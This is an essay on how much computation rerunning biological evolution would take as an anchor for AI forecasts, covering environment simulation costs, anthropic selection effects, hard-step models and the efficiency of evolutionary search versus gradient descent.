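Computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018) quotes an estimate by Matthew Mahoney that does count such processes. Mahoney starts with 1e31 cells, each with a million base pairs of DNA, or about 1e37 bits in all. If cells copy themselves every 1e6 seconds (about 12 days), they go through 1e11 rounds of copying in three billion years, which makes 1e48 copy operations in total. He raises this to about 1e50 to include reading the DNA and making proteins.

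Mahoney expected computers to match the speed at which cells work, about 1e33 operations per second, around 2080. He assumed that the world's computing power was 1e20 operations per second and would grow tenfold every five years. At the speed of cells, the computation would still take another three billion years. Finishing it in one year would require computers nine or ten orders of magnitude faster, which would take nearly half a century more at Mahoney's rate of growth.

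Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, so it can be used to check estimates that count molecular operations. If each operation erases at least one bit, the energy captured by photosynthesis since it began could power at most 2e51 operations. Mahoney's estimate of 1e50 is within this limit, but only if cells are efficient. At ten times the minimum energy per operation, his estimate implies about a third of the power that photosynthesis captures today, and at 10,000 times the minimum it implies far more than photosynthesis captures.

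*An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* gives a much higher speed, 1e39 operations per second, for the hypothetical case in which cells read all the DNA on Earth at once. By the same test, this would take more than twenty times the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The speed is also 10,000 times the ceiling of 1e35 bits per second that Gorshkov calculated from photosynthesis, as *Life's Energy and Information* reports. Living things could therefore never have worked at that speed, and the 1e39 figure is a measure of how much DNA exists.

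The highest estimate, 1e60 FLOP, comes from a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that neurons have no "privileged position" in evolution. When a person learns, activity in the brain directly improves the brain. In evolution, what changes is the DNA, and a nerve impulse matters only if it affects survival and reproduction, as a heartbeat or a change in the weather also can. Meandering Moose therefore wanted to simulate everything at the level of molecules, and multiplied:

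- 1e10 people
- 1e28 atoms per person
- 1e6 to cover other life and the environment
- 1 operation per atom per second
- 1e16 seconds

The product is 1e60, which is 1e19 times Cotra's estimate. The post gives the product as 1e70. Ahuja and Schmidt take this for a typing error, but the post also describes the result as 1e30 times Cotra's estimate.

This is not an upper bound even for a simulation of atoms. The 1e44 atoms in the calculation weigh about a seventh as much as the atmosphere, and the oceans are far heavier. One operation per atom per second is also much too low, as Meandering Moose concedes. Programs that simulate molecules usually advance in steps of about a femtosecond (1e-15 seconds), and even one operation per atom per step would raise the total to 1e75.

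I think the point about neurons is right, but it does not imply that a simulation must model atoms. Selection depends on which animals survive and breed, and a simulation could in principle get those outcomes roughly right without tracking molecules. Meandering Moose does not expect engineers to need anything like 1e60 operations, and concludes only that people should be less certain about forecast dates.

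Counting atoms also changes which quantity is being estimated. Energy limits E, the computation organisms performed, but not R, the computation needed to rerun the process, because simulating a physical event can take far more operations than the event itself could be said to perform. Ahuja and Schmidt make this point about their own estimate. A simulated Earth might need more energy than the real one ever received, so even a correct energy limit doesn't tell us how much computation simulating the environment would take.

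### Adding a world to the neurons

Nuño Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that a simulation has to calculate the stimuli neurons respond to, as well as the neurons themselves. A program that learns Go, for example, needs a board as well as a player. Sempere accepts that rerunning evolution would very likely produce something as intelligent as humans, but he doubts that Cotra's figure covers all the computation required. He thinks it could be too low by anything up to many orders of magnitude.

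The essay gives two reference points for the computing power needed to simulate an environment. The recommended hardware for Minecraft has a peak speed of about 5e11 FLOP/s, while a supercomputer built for weather forecasting runs at 60 petaFLOPS, or 6e16 FLOP/s. Misha Yagudin, who reviewed the essay, suggested that the environment doesn't matter if it adds only 10% to the total, because the model is too imprecise. In his view, doubling the total would be concerning, a tenfold increase would be a mistake, and a factor of 1e10 would be "a disaster".

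The compute needed to simulate an environment depends on the number of worlds and the detail in each. The table uses Cotra's figure of 1e16 seconds of evolution and compares each option with her estimate of 1e41 FLOP for neurons.

| Environment | FLOP per simulated second | Total (FLOP) | Relative to the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Minecraft-grade world, shared by all animals | 5e11 | 5e27 | negligible |
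| One weather supercomputer, running in real time | 6e16 | 6e32 | negligible |
| A 1e12 FLOP/s processor for every 10-metre square of the Earth's surface | 5e24 | 5e40 | half as much |
| A separate Minecraft-grade world for each of 1e21 animals | 5e32 | 5e48 | 5e7 times as much |

In one example, Ahuja and Schmidt estimate that simulating a global atmosphere would take 4e29 FLOP, assuming the machine runs for as long as the history it simulates. They note that this estimate is too high. By their figures, one simulated day takes 4e16 FLOP, or about 5e11 FLOP per simulated second, which is about as much as Minecraft takes.

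But such a model would be too coarse to serve as a worm's environment, because weather models divide the air into cells that are typically kilometres wide and treat each cell as uniform. Making the cells ten times smaller in every direction multiplies their number by a thousand, and the model usually also has to take time steps a tenth as long, so the computation required rises by a factor of about 10,000. At that rate, simulating the atmosphere would take as much computation as simulating the neurons in Cotra's estimate once the cells were about 2,000 times smaller, or metres wide.

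The third row of the table comes from a reply to Sempere. A commenter pointed out that if the neurons take 1e25 FLOP per simulated second, using another 4e24 for the environment would hardly change the total. The Earth's surface is about 5e14 square metres, so this is roughly enough to give every 10-metre square its own high-end graphics card. The commenter thought this would allow very detailed physics. An engineer could also use a smaller planet with more habitable land, or concentrate the computation where the animals are.

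Sempere was not persuaded that the squares would fit together, since animals and objects move between them and the world has to stay consistent. A world in which everything can affect everything else is also harder to divide among machines, so the simulation would run more slowly even with the same number of operations.

Crowding is another difficulty. With 1e21 worms on the planet, each square contains 200 million of them, and each worm's share of the processor is about 5,000 FLOP/s. That share has to simulate its body, the soil around it, the bacteria it eats and the chemicals it follows. The commenter agreed that a graphics card for every worm would add about seven orders of magnitude, but didn't think the worms mattered that much. A card for each human-sized animal would be feasible, because there would be only about ten billion of them.

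An engineer could reasonably leave out the worms' surroundings, but doing so undermines Cotra's estimate of 1e41, because worms supply nearly all the neurons it counts. If worms matter that much, the simulation needs an environment for them, and if they don't, the estimate should be based on some other animal. Even so, the 5e48 in the last row is too high as a best guess, since a nervous system with 300 neurons can't make use of a world rendered for a human player. If affordable computation grew by half an order of magnitude a year, that figure would delay the date by 15 years.

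### How realistic the environment must be

In her report, Cotra observed that programs that play video games use about as much computation as the games themselves. She expected the computation needed for environments to grow no faster than that needed for the systems that learn in them. She also thought that some abstract mathematical environments could require very little computation and still be rich enough to support great intelligence. If the pattern in games holds for evolution, simulating the environment would roughly double the total computation, which is minor next to a spread of five orders of magnitude. But people designed these games to run on ordinary computers, so her observation is weak evidence about what a world must contain for intelligence to evolve in it.

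Shulman and Bostrom prefer an artificial environment that rewards reasoning, whereas the sceptic they imagine insists on something close to our ancestors' real surroundings. Their preference is sensible as engineering, and a designer could also leave out long periods in which nothing relevant to intelligence happened. Yampolskiy also rejects the idea that simulated worlds have been too simple. He points out that self-modifying viruses have existed on the Internet for years, and that online worlds such as Second Life resemble the real one fairly closely. Neither comparison proves much, because nobody applied anything like evolution's amount of selection in those places. The lack of intelligent viruses therefore does not show whether the surroundings were rich enough.

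Winfield gives the sceptic better support. He describes an experiment by Auerbach and Bongard that evolved the bodies of virtual creatures, in which more complex surroundings led to more complex creatures. The creatures only had to move efficiently across a ridged, icy landscape, but the experiment still took 100 processor-years on a supercomputing cluster. Winfield concludes that complex artificial creatures will need whole ecosystems of species evolving together, which he expects to use an enormous amount of energy.

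Still, much of what makes an ecosystem demanding is other animals, and the neuron counts already include their nervous systems. Simulating the bodies of predators, prey and rivals would take extra computation, as would simulating plants, microbes and the physical landscape. Another way to reduce the computation is to use recorded data, as today's AI systems do. One reply to Sempere suggested this, but a recording does not respond to what an animal tries, so someone would have to record the consequences of a vast number of possible actions.

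Ahuja and Schmidt summarise Jennifer Lin's review of Cotra's report. Lin thinks today's virtual reality is good enough that building the environment would not hold up progress, but she expects that simulating it could take a significant fraction of the total computation. She adds that a rerun of evolution also needs simulated senses and limbs to connect each brain to its world.

Ahuja and Schmidt originally tried to estimate the compute needed to simulate the environment. They spent about 15 hours looking for the simplest world that could produce intelligence. One idea was to include only the detail that our ancestors with the sharpest senses could perceive, but that would leave out microorganisms, which shaped human evolution even though no ancestor could see them. A smaller planet would have less varied habitats and fewer animals, and therefore fewer mutations. They gave up, partly because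 each simplification required a guess about which parts of evolutionary history were unnecessary. An engineer would have to make those guesses anyway. Once the environment is included, 1e41 no longer measures something that actually happened. The compute needed could be higher or lower, depending on the simplest world that would suffice, which nobody has yet been able to specify.

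## The evolutionary record and how much luck was needed

Even with enough computation and a rich enough world, a rerun of evolution could fail to produce any animal more intelligent than a fish. The expected amount of computation needed to succeed depends on p, the probability that one Earth-like history produces general intelligence. Counting neurons or worms doesn't help to estimate p, because the count would be the same whether most planets with life produce intelligence or Earth was the only success among 1e20 such planets.

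The fact that a trait evolved is normally some evidence about how hard it is to evolve, but this doesn't hold for intelligence, because nobody would be here to ask if intelligence had not evolved. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, compares intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins have. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on our planet, so its presence suggests that it isn't.

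### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this observation selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading rules with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see into another room. One person, who knows all this, then learns that her room is among the first ten and has to work out the probability that the coin landed heads.

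Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), she should reason as if she were a random sample from all the observers in her reference class, the group she counts herself among. Heads and tails are equally likely before she learns her room number. Once she learns that it is low, she should favour heads, because everyone has a low number if the coin landed heads and only 1% do if it landed tails. Heads is then 100 times as likely as tails, so its probability is 100/101.

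Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), her existence is also evidence for hypotheses with many observers. Before she learns her number, she should think tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Her low number then favours heads by the same factor, so she ends at even odds. Shulman illustrates the intuition with a radio show that flips a coin and calls one random number from the directory on heads and 100 on tails. Someone who gets a call has good reason to bet on tails.

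The reasoning about the coin also applies to two hypotheses about evolution: the easy hypothesis, that intelligence arises on most planets with life, and the hard hypothesis, that it arises on only one in 1e1000. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, then under SSA the existence of humans is no evidence either way, since on both hypotheses every member of the class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. Under SIA, our existence favours the easy hypothesis by a factor of about 1e1000, because there would be about that many times more observers like us if it were true. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if all the other evidence made the hard hypothesis a trillion trillion times as likely as the easy one, a follower of SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hard hypothesis is false.

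SIA therefore settles the question in favour of easy intelligence almost regardless of the fossil evidence, while SSA leaves it open and, combined with the timing argument below, can lead to the opposite conclusion. Both rules have problems. Under SIA, anyone who gives any initial probability to the universe containing infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it does. SSA gives different answers for different reference classes. If the woman's class includes only people in the first ten rooms, she learns nothing about the coin from her room number.

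Even under SIA, the more favourable rule, a rerun of evolution might need thousands of attempts. If intelligence evolved too easily, it would usually appear earlier in a planet's life than ours did, and aliens might already have colonised the Earth. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA is compatible with intelligence evolving some orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system.

### Carter's timing argument

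Under SSA the existence of humans is not evidence, but the date of their arrival is. The physicist Brandon Carter built an argument on that date in 1983, which Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, set out before criticising it. Carter noticed that humans appeared about 5 billion years into the roughly 10-billion-year life of the Sun. He then considered how long intelligence would take to evolve, on average, on a planet that stayed habitable forever:

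- If the average were much shorter than the Sun's life, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth.
- If it were about equal to the Sun's life, that would be a coincidence, because biology and the physics of stars have little to do with each other.
- If it were much longer, most planets would run out of time, and the few that succeeded would tend to do so after using up a good part of it.

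Carter accepted the last of these and inferred that intelligent life is rare.

There is a fairly strong case that intelligence does not evolve very easily. Shulman asks what we would think if it had appeared in the first 1% of the Earth's habitable period. We would take that as evidence that intelligence evolves easily, so its appearance about four-fifths of the way through must be evidence against that. But the date cannot show how hard intelligence is to evolve. Whether it takes 100 billion years on average or 1e1000 years, it would appear at nearly the same time on the planets where it does evolve. How seriously to take the 1e1000 figure depends on what one believed before considering the date.

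*Must Early Life Be Easy?*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), explains why the time a hard step took in a successful case is a poor guide to its difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom quote his illustration, in which someone has to pick five locks in a row by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Each person has one hour, and we hear only about those who open all five. In one successful example, the times in increasing order are about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two shortest probably belong to the two easiest locks. The other three are nearly the same, although the hardest lock takes 100 times as long on average as the easiest of the three. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would take only 0.2 or 0.3 hours in a typical success. For the same reason, life's early appearance on Earth does not show that life starts easily.

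### The mathematics of hard steps

A hard step is an evolutionary transition whose expected waiting time exceeds the planet's habitable lifetime. Suppose that each step has a constant chance λ of happening per year once the previous step is complete. As *Try-Menu-Combo Filter Steps* explains, the chance that one such step has happened by time t is roughly proportional to t while that chance is small. For n steps that must happen in order, the chance that all of them are complete by time t is about

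λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × tⁿ / n!

The division by n! is there because only one of the n! possible orders counts. To find the distribution of arrival dates among planets that succeed, divide this by the chance of finishing before the habitable period ends at time T:

P(finished by t, given success by T) = (t/T)ⁿ

The λs cancel, so the arrival date depends on the number of hard steps, not their difficulty. *Role of stellar physics in regulating the critical steps for life* (2018) gives the same formula and a mean gap of T/(n + 1) between steps, which is also the mean time between the last step and the end of the habitable period.

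According to Shulman and Bostrom, Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps and 1.1 billion years of habitability left, only 21% of planets that evolve intelligence would do so as early as the Earth did. The formula reproduces this figure if 4.4 of 5.5 billion years have passed:

(4.4 / 5.5)⁷ = 0.8⁷ = 0.21

With twenty hard steps the figure falls to about 1%, and with a hundred it is 2 in 10 billion. Our ancestors therefore cannot have depended on hundreds of extremely lucky events. If the time remaining equals the average gap, there were four hard steps, since 5.5 / 5 = 1.1. Four is also the best guess in Watson (2008).

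The bound limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one is. A single step with a chance of one in 1e1000 passes the test easily, since 80% of the planets that got through it would do so at least as early as Earth did. *Fewer Harder Steps* adds that if some of Earth's history was taken up by slow but reliable processes, such as the build-up of oxygen, the bound allows fewer hard steps, and these must be harder on average to make intelligence equally rare.

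The number also depends on when the Earth will become uninhabitable. Mills and colleagues cite estimates of 1.0 to 1.9 billion years from now. With 1.9 billion years left, the figure for seven steps falls from 21% to about 8%. Carter assumed that about half of the available time remained, which would put the seven-step figure below 1%, and he allowed only one or two hard steps.

Shulman and Bostrom note that a star with 90% of the Sun's mass lasts about 30% longer, and that lighter stars are more common than stars like the Sun. With six hard steps, 30% more time makes success nearly five times as likely (1.3⁶ = 4.8). If there were many hard steps, we should therefore expect to orbit a lighter star. The fact that we orbit the Sun is mild evidence for fewer steps, unless planets around lighter stars are poor places for life.

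The model also assumes that a completed step is permanent, but an asteroid could wipe out the organisms that carry it. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, by Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, extends Carter's model to catastrophes that undo a step. Life on a planet then has to complete the steps before the next catastrophe, so where it succeeds, the steps occur closer together than the simple formula predicts. The number of hard steps could therefore be higher than their timing suggests. Shulman and Bostrom expect only a modest effect at plausible rates of catastrophe, because planets with long quiet periods have more chances to complete the steps.

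### Waiting for oxygen

Carter rejected the idea that intelligence evolves easily, partly because he could think of no reason why our arrival should have been delayed. Mills and colleagues think there are several reasons, the best known being a lack of oxygen. Judging by the highest settlements, people need at least about 53 to 59% of today's oxygen to live somewhere permanently. The atmosphere did not reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago, so the Earth was unfit for humans for the first 91% of its history. Complex cells and animals need far less oxygen, but there was too little even for them during the first 52%.

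Mills and colleagues examine five popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, the eukaryotic cell, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The average gap between these is 0.84 billion years, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest. This spacing fits the hard-step model quite well. But the main reason to think the events were improbable is that each seems to have happened only once, and Mills and colleagues offer other explanations for this.

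One explanation for why a transition seems to have happened only once is that other lineages also made it but died out. The amoeba *Paulinella* acquired photosynthetic structures from bacteria 90 to 140 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants, which had done something similar more than a billion years ago. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*. If they had lived and died out in the Precambrian, nobody today would know that the transition had happened twice. Another explanation is that the first lineage to make a transition occupies the available niches and keeps later ones out. It may also destroy the conditions that made the transition possible. For example, photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, which would prevent life from starting again.

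Mills and colleagues present their model as a testable alternative to the hard-step model, not a refutation of it. On their account, intelligence was probable once the environment allowed it. If so, p would be near one for a rerun, and an engineer could shorten the wait by supplying modern oxygen levels from the start. That would reduce Cotra's count only slightly, because her count starts with the first neurons, which she dates to roughly a billion years ago, after most of the waiting was over.

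In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson concedes that each transition might have had to wait for the right conditions. He objects that this explains neither why the universe looks empty nor why the gaps between transitions are so similar to the time the Earth has left. The second objection seems weaker to me than he suggests. People chose the candidates after seeing the record, from a longer list of possible transitions (an early list had ten), so gaps that agree within a factor of two or three aren't very surprising. It is harder to explain why the universe looks empty. If intelligence is common, something must nearly always stop it from spreading visibly through space, and Hanson complains that Mills and colleagues never discuss what that might be.

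His reply also distinguishes two kinds of luck that matter for a rerun. In a "try-try" step, evolution keeps searching until it succeeds, so more time helps. In a "try-once" step, the system falls into one state and stays there, so more time does not help if that state is the wrong one. The formula (t/T)ⁿ describes only try-try steps.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Evidence from outside our own line of descent avoids much of the selection effect. Humans could not study intelligence unless their own ancestors had evolved it, but they could do so even if octopuses had never become clever. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% of planets like ours or on all of them. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that, under SSA, finding echolocation on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first. Clever animals on distant branches of the evolutionary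 tree can serve as evidence in the same way.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system, and the nematodes that dominate Cotra's count also descend from it. Yet octopuses evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles have, along with good memories, visual communication and tool use. Our common ancestor with crows and ravens lived about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without prior training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants separated from our line about 100 million years ago. They use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in a mirror, and one review that Shulman and Bostrom cite ranks them with the non-human great apes.

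So evolution got from something like a worm to tool use and complex learning several times, on one planet and in about half a billion years. This is strong evidence that getting from simple nervous systems to crow-level brains didn't need extraordinary luck. It also leaves fewer steps at which intelligence could have been hard to evolve, which should lower the overall probability that it was. The evidence has three main gaps.

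All these animals share ancestors, and so share any luck those ancestors had. Nervous systems may have evolved only once, in which case the record doesn't show how hard they were to evolve. The animals' worm-like ancestor could also have had some less visible feature that later made large brains possible. Something similar happened with eyes, which evolved separately in many lineages and look very different, but all use proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor already had. The animals also share a planet, so a well-timed asteroid impact that removed the dinosaurs would have helped crows, elephants and humans alike.

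Similar behaviour can also come from very different mechanisms. Chess programs beat people at chess, but their algorithms can't be extended to most other tasks, and an octopus's brain might be limited in the same way. Shulman and Bostrom describe a "try-once" step that neither timing nor convergence would reveal. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, that the first design takes over every niche, and that few designs can develop into anything like a human brain. Most planets would then never evolve human-like intelligence. The few that started with a suitable design would have the same timeline as a planet where intelligence evolved easily, and all their animals would have inherited that design.

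The last gap is that no second species has reached human level. The simplest explanation may be that humans left no room for one, rather than that the final stretch is hard. Humans spread over the planet very quickly by evolutionary standards, became the dominant tool-users and drove many other species to extinction, so a rival would have had to evolve at nearly the same time. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence could have evolved more than once among our close relatives, with our own species eliminating the rest, though researchers still debate what happened to the Neanderthals. They also cite a survey that found no higher mental ability in humans without some precursor in other animals. This only weakly favours an easy final stretch, because a difference of degree can still be hard to evolve.

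Shulman sees three possibilities. Intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve. There may be a hard step between animals such as crows and humans. Or the common ancestor may have had an unusually good neural architecture, which we observe because we couldn't have evolved without it. In that case, an engineer could copy the architecture from living animals instead of needing the same luck. Likewise, luck in the origin of life or of multicellular bodies hardly matters to someone who already has a computer. A hard step just below human level would be a much bigger obstacle, because humans are the only animals past it that an engineer could copy.

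### Turning luck into compute

Dividing the compute by p, which multiplies it by N if only one planet in N succeeds, assumes that every failed attempt starts again from nothing. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, a commenter, whom Ahuja and Schmidt identify as John Schulman, pointed out that running N separate computations and keeping the best is much less useful than running one computation N times as long. If a planet's oceans evaporate after it has completed five of six hard steps, that progress is lost, whereas a longer run keeps the five steps and has more time to reach the sixth.

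In the hard-step model, the chance of success grows as Tⁿ, where T is the length of the run and n is the number of hard steps, so doubling the length multiplies the chance by 2ⁿ. Raising the chance from 1/N to roughly even odds requires a run about N^(1/n) times as long.

Erdil took N from Hanson's model of "grabby" civilisations, which expand and visibly change their surroundings. Hanson estimated that these civilisations start about a billion light years apart, and a region of that size contains around 1e20 planets. The table applies this N to Cotra's estimate of 1e41 FLOP, assuming compute grows in proportion to the length of the run.

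| Hard steps | Run must be longer by a factor of | Orders of magnitude added | Corrected total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1e20 | 20 | 1e61 |
| 2 | 1e10 | 10 | 1e51 |
| 3 | 5e6 | 6.7 | 5e47 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 3.3 | 2e44 |
| 10 | 100 | 2 | 1e43 |
| 12 | 50 | 1.7 | 5e42 |

Ahuja and Schmidt report Erdil's correction as at most six orders of magnitude, which would raise Cotra's figure to 1e47. They give Hanson's estimate as about six hard steps, with a plausible range of 3 to 12. Three steps, the unfavourable end of that range, imply a correction close to six orders of magnitude, while the central estimate of six steps implies only a little over three. Erdil's example used ten steps and added two orders of magnitude. If affordable compute grew by half an order of magnitude a year, the correction for three steps would delay a forecast by 13 years, and the correction for six steps would delay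 it by 7.

The correction depends much more on the number of steps than on the number of planets. In his reply to Mills and colleagues, Hanson estimates that grabby life originates about once per million galaxies. At a hundred billion planets per galaxy, N would be 1e17 instead of 1e20, but the correction for six steps would fall only from 3.3 to 2.8 orders of magnitude. N could also be too high for this purpose, because it covers everything between dead matter and a civilisation that spreads through space. If most civilisations fail after reaching our level, intelligence is more common than one planet in 1e20.

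However, N^(1/n) is the smallest correction the model allows, and it applies only if the steps are about equally hard. Suppose there are three steps, and two of them take ten habitable lifetimes each on average. For the overall chance to be one in 1e20, the third must take about 1e17 lifetimes. A single longer run would have to wait for that step, so the correction would be 17 orders of magnitude instead of 6.7. The evolutionary record can't rule this out because, as Hanson's locks show, very hard steps and moderately hard ones take about the same time on planets that succeed. The limit of six orders of magnitude therefore depends on the steps being about equally hard, which no one can check against the Earth's timeline. A longer run doesn't reduce the correction for try-once steps at all, since a run that fails one has to start again.

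Erdil also gave a reason why the correction could be zero. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise it, the abilities that matter for general intelligence all developed in about the last 10 million years, while hard steps should be roughly 300 million years apart. If so, the change from apes to humans was too quick to be a hard step, and all the luck was in earlier events that an engineer does not need to repeat. Erdil was unsure whether this argument works.

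This argument has two problems. First, if everything that matters happened in the last 10 million years, the engineer has to start with a program about as capable as an ape, and someone would have to develop that program first. Second, a short final stretch doesn't rule out a hard step at the end. If everything after the last hard step is easy, observers appear soon after it, so that step may well be recent. The wait for it began when its prerequisites were in place, and those may have been animals with fairly good brains, which are much older than apes. Shulman and Bostrom therefore infer that there was at most one hard step since our split from chimpanzees, not that there were none. The gap of nearly 600 million years between the first abundant animal fossils and humans is also about what one would expect between two hard steps.

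One remaining hard step could greatly increase the compute needed. With N at 1e20, six equally hard steps and a habitable lifetime of 5.5 billion years, each step takes on average about 700 times that lifetime, or 4e12 years. That is more than 6,000 times the 600 million years for which animals have existed. Cotra's figure should rise by nearly four orders of magnitude if one of the six steps lies between the first neurons and humans, and it needs no correction for luck if none does.

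An engineer could reduce this in some ways. If the chance of a step is proportional to the number of animals that might make it, a larger population works as well as a longer run and takes less time. An engineer running many worlds could also copy any world that had passed a hard step and drop the rest, so that every run continued from that point, but would have to recognise the step when it happened. Shulman suspects that some hard steps left no obvious sign at the time. For example, an early nervous system may have been special only because it would later scale well.

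## Computer experiments on the efficiency of evolutionary search

Good engineering can reduce the computation needed to rerun evolution, while bad luck can only increase it. In the formula for R, s is the fraction of evolution's computation that remains after such savings. The table applies the savings that Shulman and Bostrom thought possible (5, 10 and 25 orders of magnitude) to the two biological counts. The last column assumes that affordable computation grows by half an order of magnitude a year.

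| Saving (orders of magnitude) | Cotra's 1e41 FLOP becomes | Shulman and Bostrom's 3e44 FLOP becomes | Date moves forward by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1e36 | 3e39 | 10 years |
| 10 | 1e31 | 3e34 | 20 years |
| 25 | 1e16 | 3e19 | 50 years |

People have run evolutionary searches larger than 1e16 FLOP, which the K computer could perform in one second. Yampolskiy quotes a report by John Koza, who established genetic programming (the evolution of computer programs) in the 1990s. Koza's longest run took 28.8 days, apparently on a machine with 1,000 nodes. If each node sustained 1e9 FLOP/s, which is probably generous, the run used 2.5e18 FLOP. It produced two patentable inventions, but nothing close to general intelligence. If Cotra's count is roughly right, Koza's methods did not reduce the compute needed by anything like 25 orders of magnitude.

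Most of the waste on Shulman and Bostrom's list comes from what natural selection favored, such as resistance to parasites. Two other items concern how evolution searches. Selection makes no use of similarities between the effects of different mutations. It can also get stuck in a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse, whereas an engineer might notice the problem and make the search explore more widely. Theory and experiments provide some evidence about both problems.

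### How much a generation of selection can learn

*Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* repeats an argument that if two parents have 16 children and two survive, selection adds at most three bits of information per generation. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and picking one child out of eight takes three such answers (log₂ 8 = 3).

By the same reasoning, picking the single best of N candidates gives at most log₂ N bits. That is about 70 bits for Cotra's 1e21 worms and 40 bits for 1e12 worms, so testing a billion times fewer worms would lose less than half of the information. This supports Cotra's suspicion that natural populations are far larger than an efficient search needs, although a large population also finds rare mutations sooner and keeps more than one good candidate.

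Shulman and Bostrom cite upper limits that the physicist David MacKay worked out for how fast a population can evolve with and without sexual reproduction. In his simple model, a genome has G bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. If variation comes only from mutation, the population gains at most about one bit per generation. If parents also mix their genes, it can gain on the order of √G bits.

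The square root comes from the spread of fitness in the population. When half the bits are good and well mixed, the number of good bits per individual has a standard deviation of √G/2. Keeping the better half of the population raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4 × √G. Mating then shuffles the survivors' genes, which restores most of the variation for the next generation. If G is 1e8, the first generation gains about 4,000 bits. The three-bit argument doesn't account for this gain because it treats each family separately, whereas sex combines good bits from different families.

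An addendum to the post reports that simulations of sexual populations also failed to match its conclusions. In the original simulation, each pair had four children and half of the population survived. Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the amount of genetic information a population could maintain rose with the inverse square of the mutation rate. MacKay's model gives the same relation for sexual populations. Without sex, the amount rises only with the inverse of the mutation rate.

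In this model, however, sex mainly saves time rather than computation, which depends on the total number of candidates tested. Each good bit improves an individual's chances by only about one part in √G, so many good bits will disappear by chance unless the population has at least about √G members. Roughly √G generations of √G candidates make about G tests in total. When G is 1e8, a well-tuned search by mutation alone needs perhaps tens of times as many tests, spread over far more generations.

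The model adds up the effects of the bits, but in real genomes the effect of one gene depends on others, and mating can break up combinations that work well together. The gain of √G bits is therefore too optimistic for many real problems. Andrews and Salzberg, in *Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution*, generalised MacKay's model to help compare genetic algorithms, which combine candidates, with methods that repeatedly make random changes to one candidate and keep the improvements.

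### A direction instead of a score

Gradient descent gets much more information from each test than evolutionary search does. A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Backpropagation works backwards from the network's error to calculate how a slight change in each parameter would affect that error. This takes about twice as much computation as running the network forwards. The computation of about three forward runs is therefore enough to find which way to move every parameter, whether there are a thousand or a trillion. A fitness test gives only one number, which does not show which parameters were responsible for the result.

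One can still estimate the gradient from scores alone. An evolution strategy, or ES, is an evolutionary algorithm that does this in four steps:

1. Make N copies of the network and add small random changes to every parameter of each copy.
2. Score each copy.
3. Average the random changes, giving more weight to those that led to higher scores.
4. Move the original network in the direction of that average, and repeat.

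Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, write the estimate as

gradient ≈ (1 / (σN)) × Σ vᵢ × f(μ + σvᵢ)

Here μ is the current list of parameters, vᵢ is the i-th random change, σ sets its size, and f is the score.

How large N must be depends on d, the number of parameters. Each random change has a useful part along the true gradient and d − 1 parts in other directions, which average out only slowly. If the score is nearly linear over such small changes, and one subtracts the average score first, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about

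√(N / (N + d))

A cosine of 1 means the two directions agree exactly, and 0 means they are perpendicular. With a million parameters and 100 copies, the cosine is 0.01. Raising it to 0.7 takes a million copies, one for each parameter, and about 300,000 times as much computation as backpropagation.

If most parameters hardly affect the score, errors in them do little harm. The d in the formula then stands for the number of independent directions that matter, which can be far smaller than the number of parameters. How much an engineer saves by using gradients depends heavily on d.

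As a rough estimate, if all 7,500 of a nematode's synapses mattered, gradients would make the search about 2,500 times more efficient, a saving of 3.4 orders of magnitude. If each of the roughly 3e9 base pairs in a human genome mattered, the saving would be about nine orders of magnitude. But nobody can calculate how changing one base pair would affect an animal's success, because that would mean tracing the effect through its growth and whole life. Gradients can train a brain-like network once someone has chosen its design and a task with a measurable error, whereas evolution also had to find the design.

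Evolution had help from learning. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* assumes that a brain makes at least two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection acts once. Except for what animals teach one another, everything they learn is lost when they die, but an engineer can copy a trained network's parameters into its offspring. This could save a great deal of computation when simulating animals that learn for years, but would save much less in Cotra's count, which consists mostly of worms.

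### Rewards for intermediate steps

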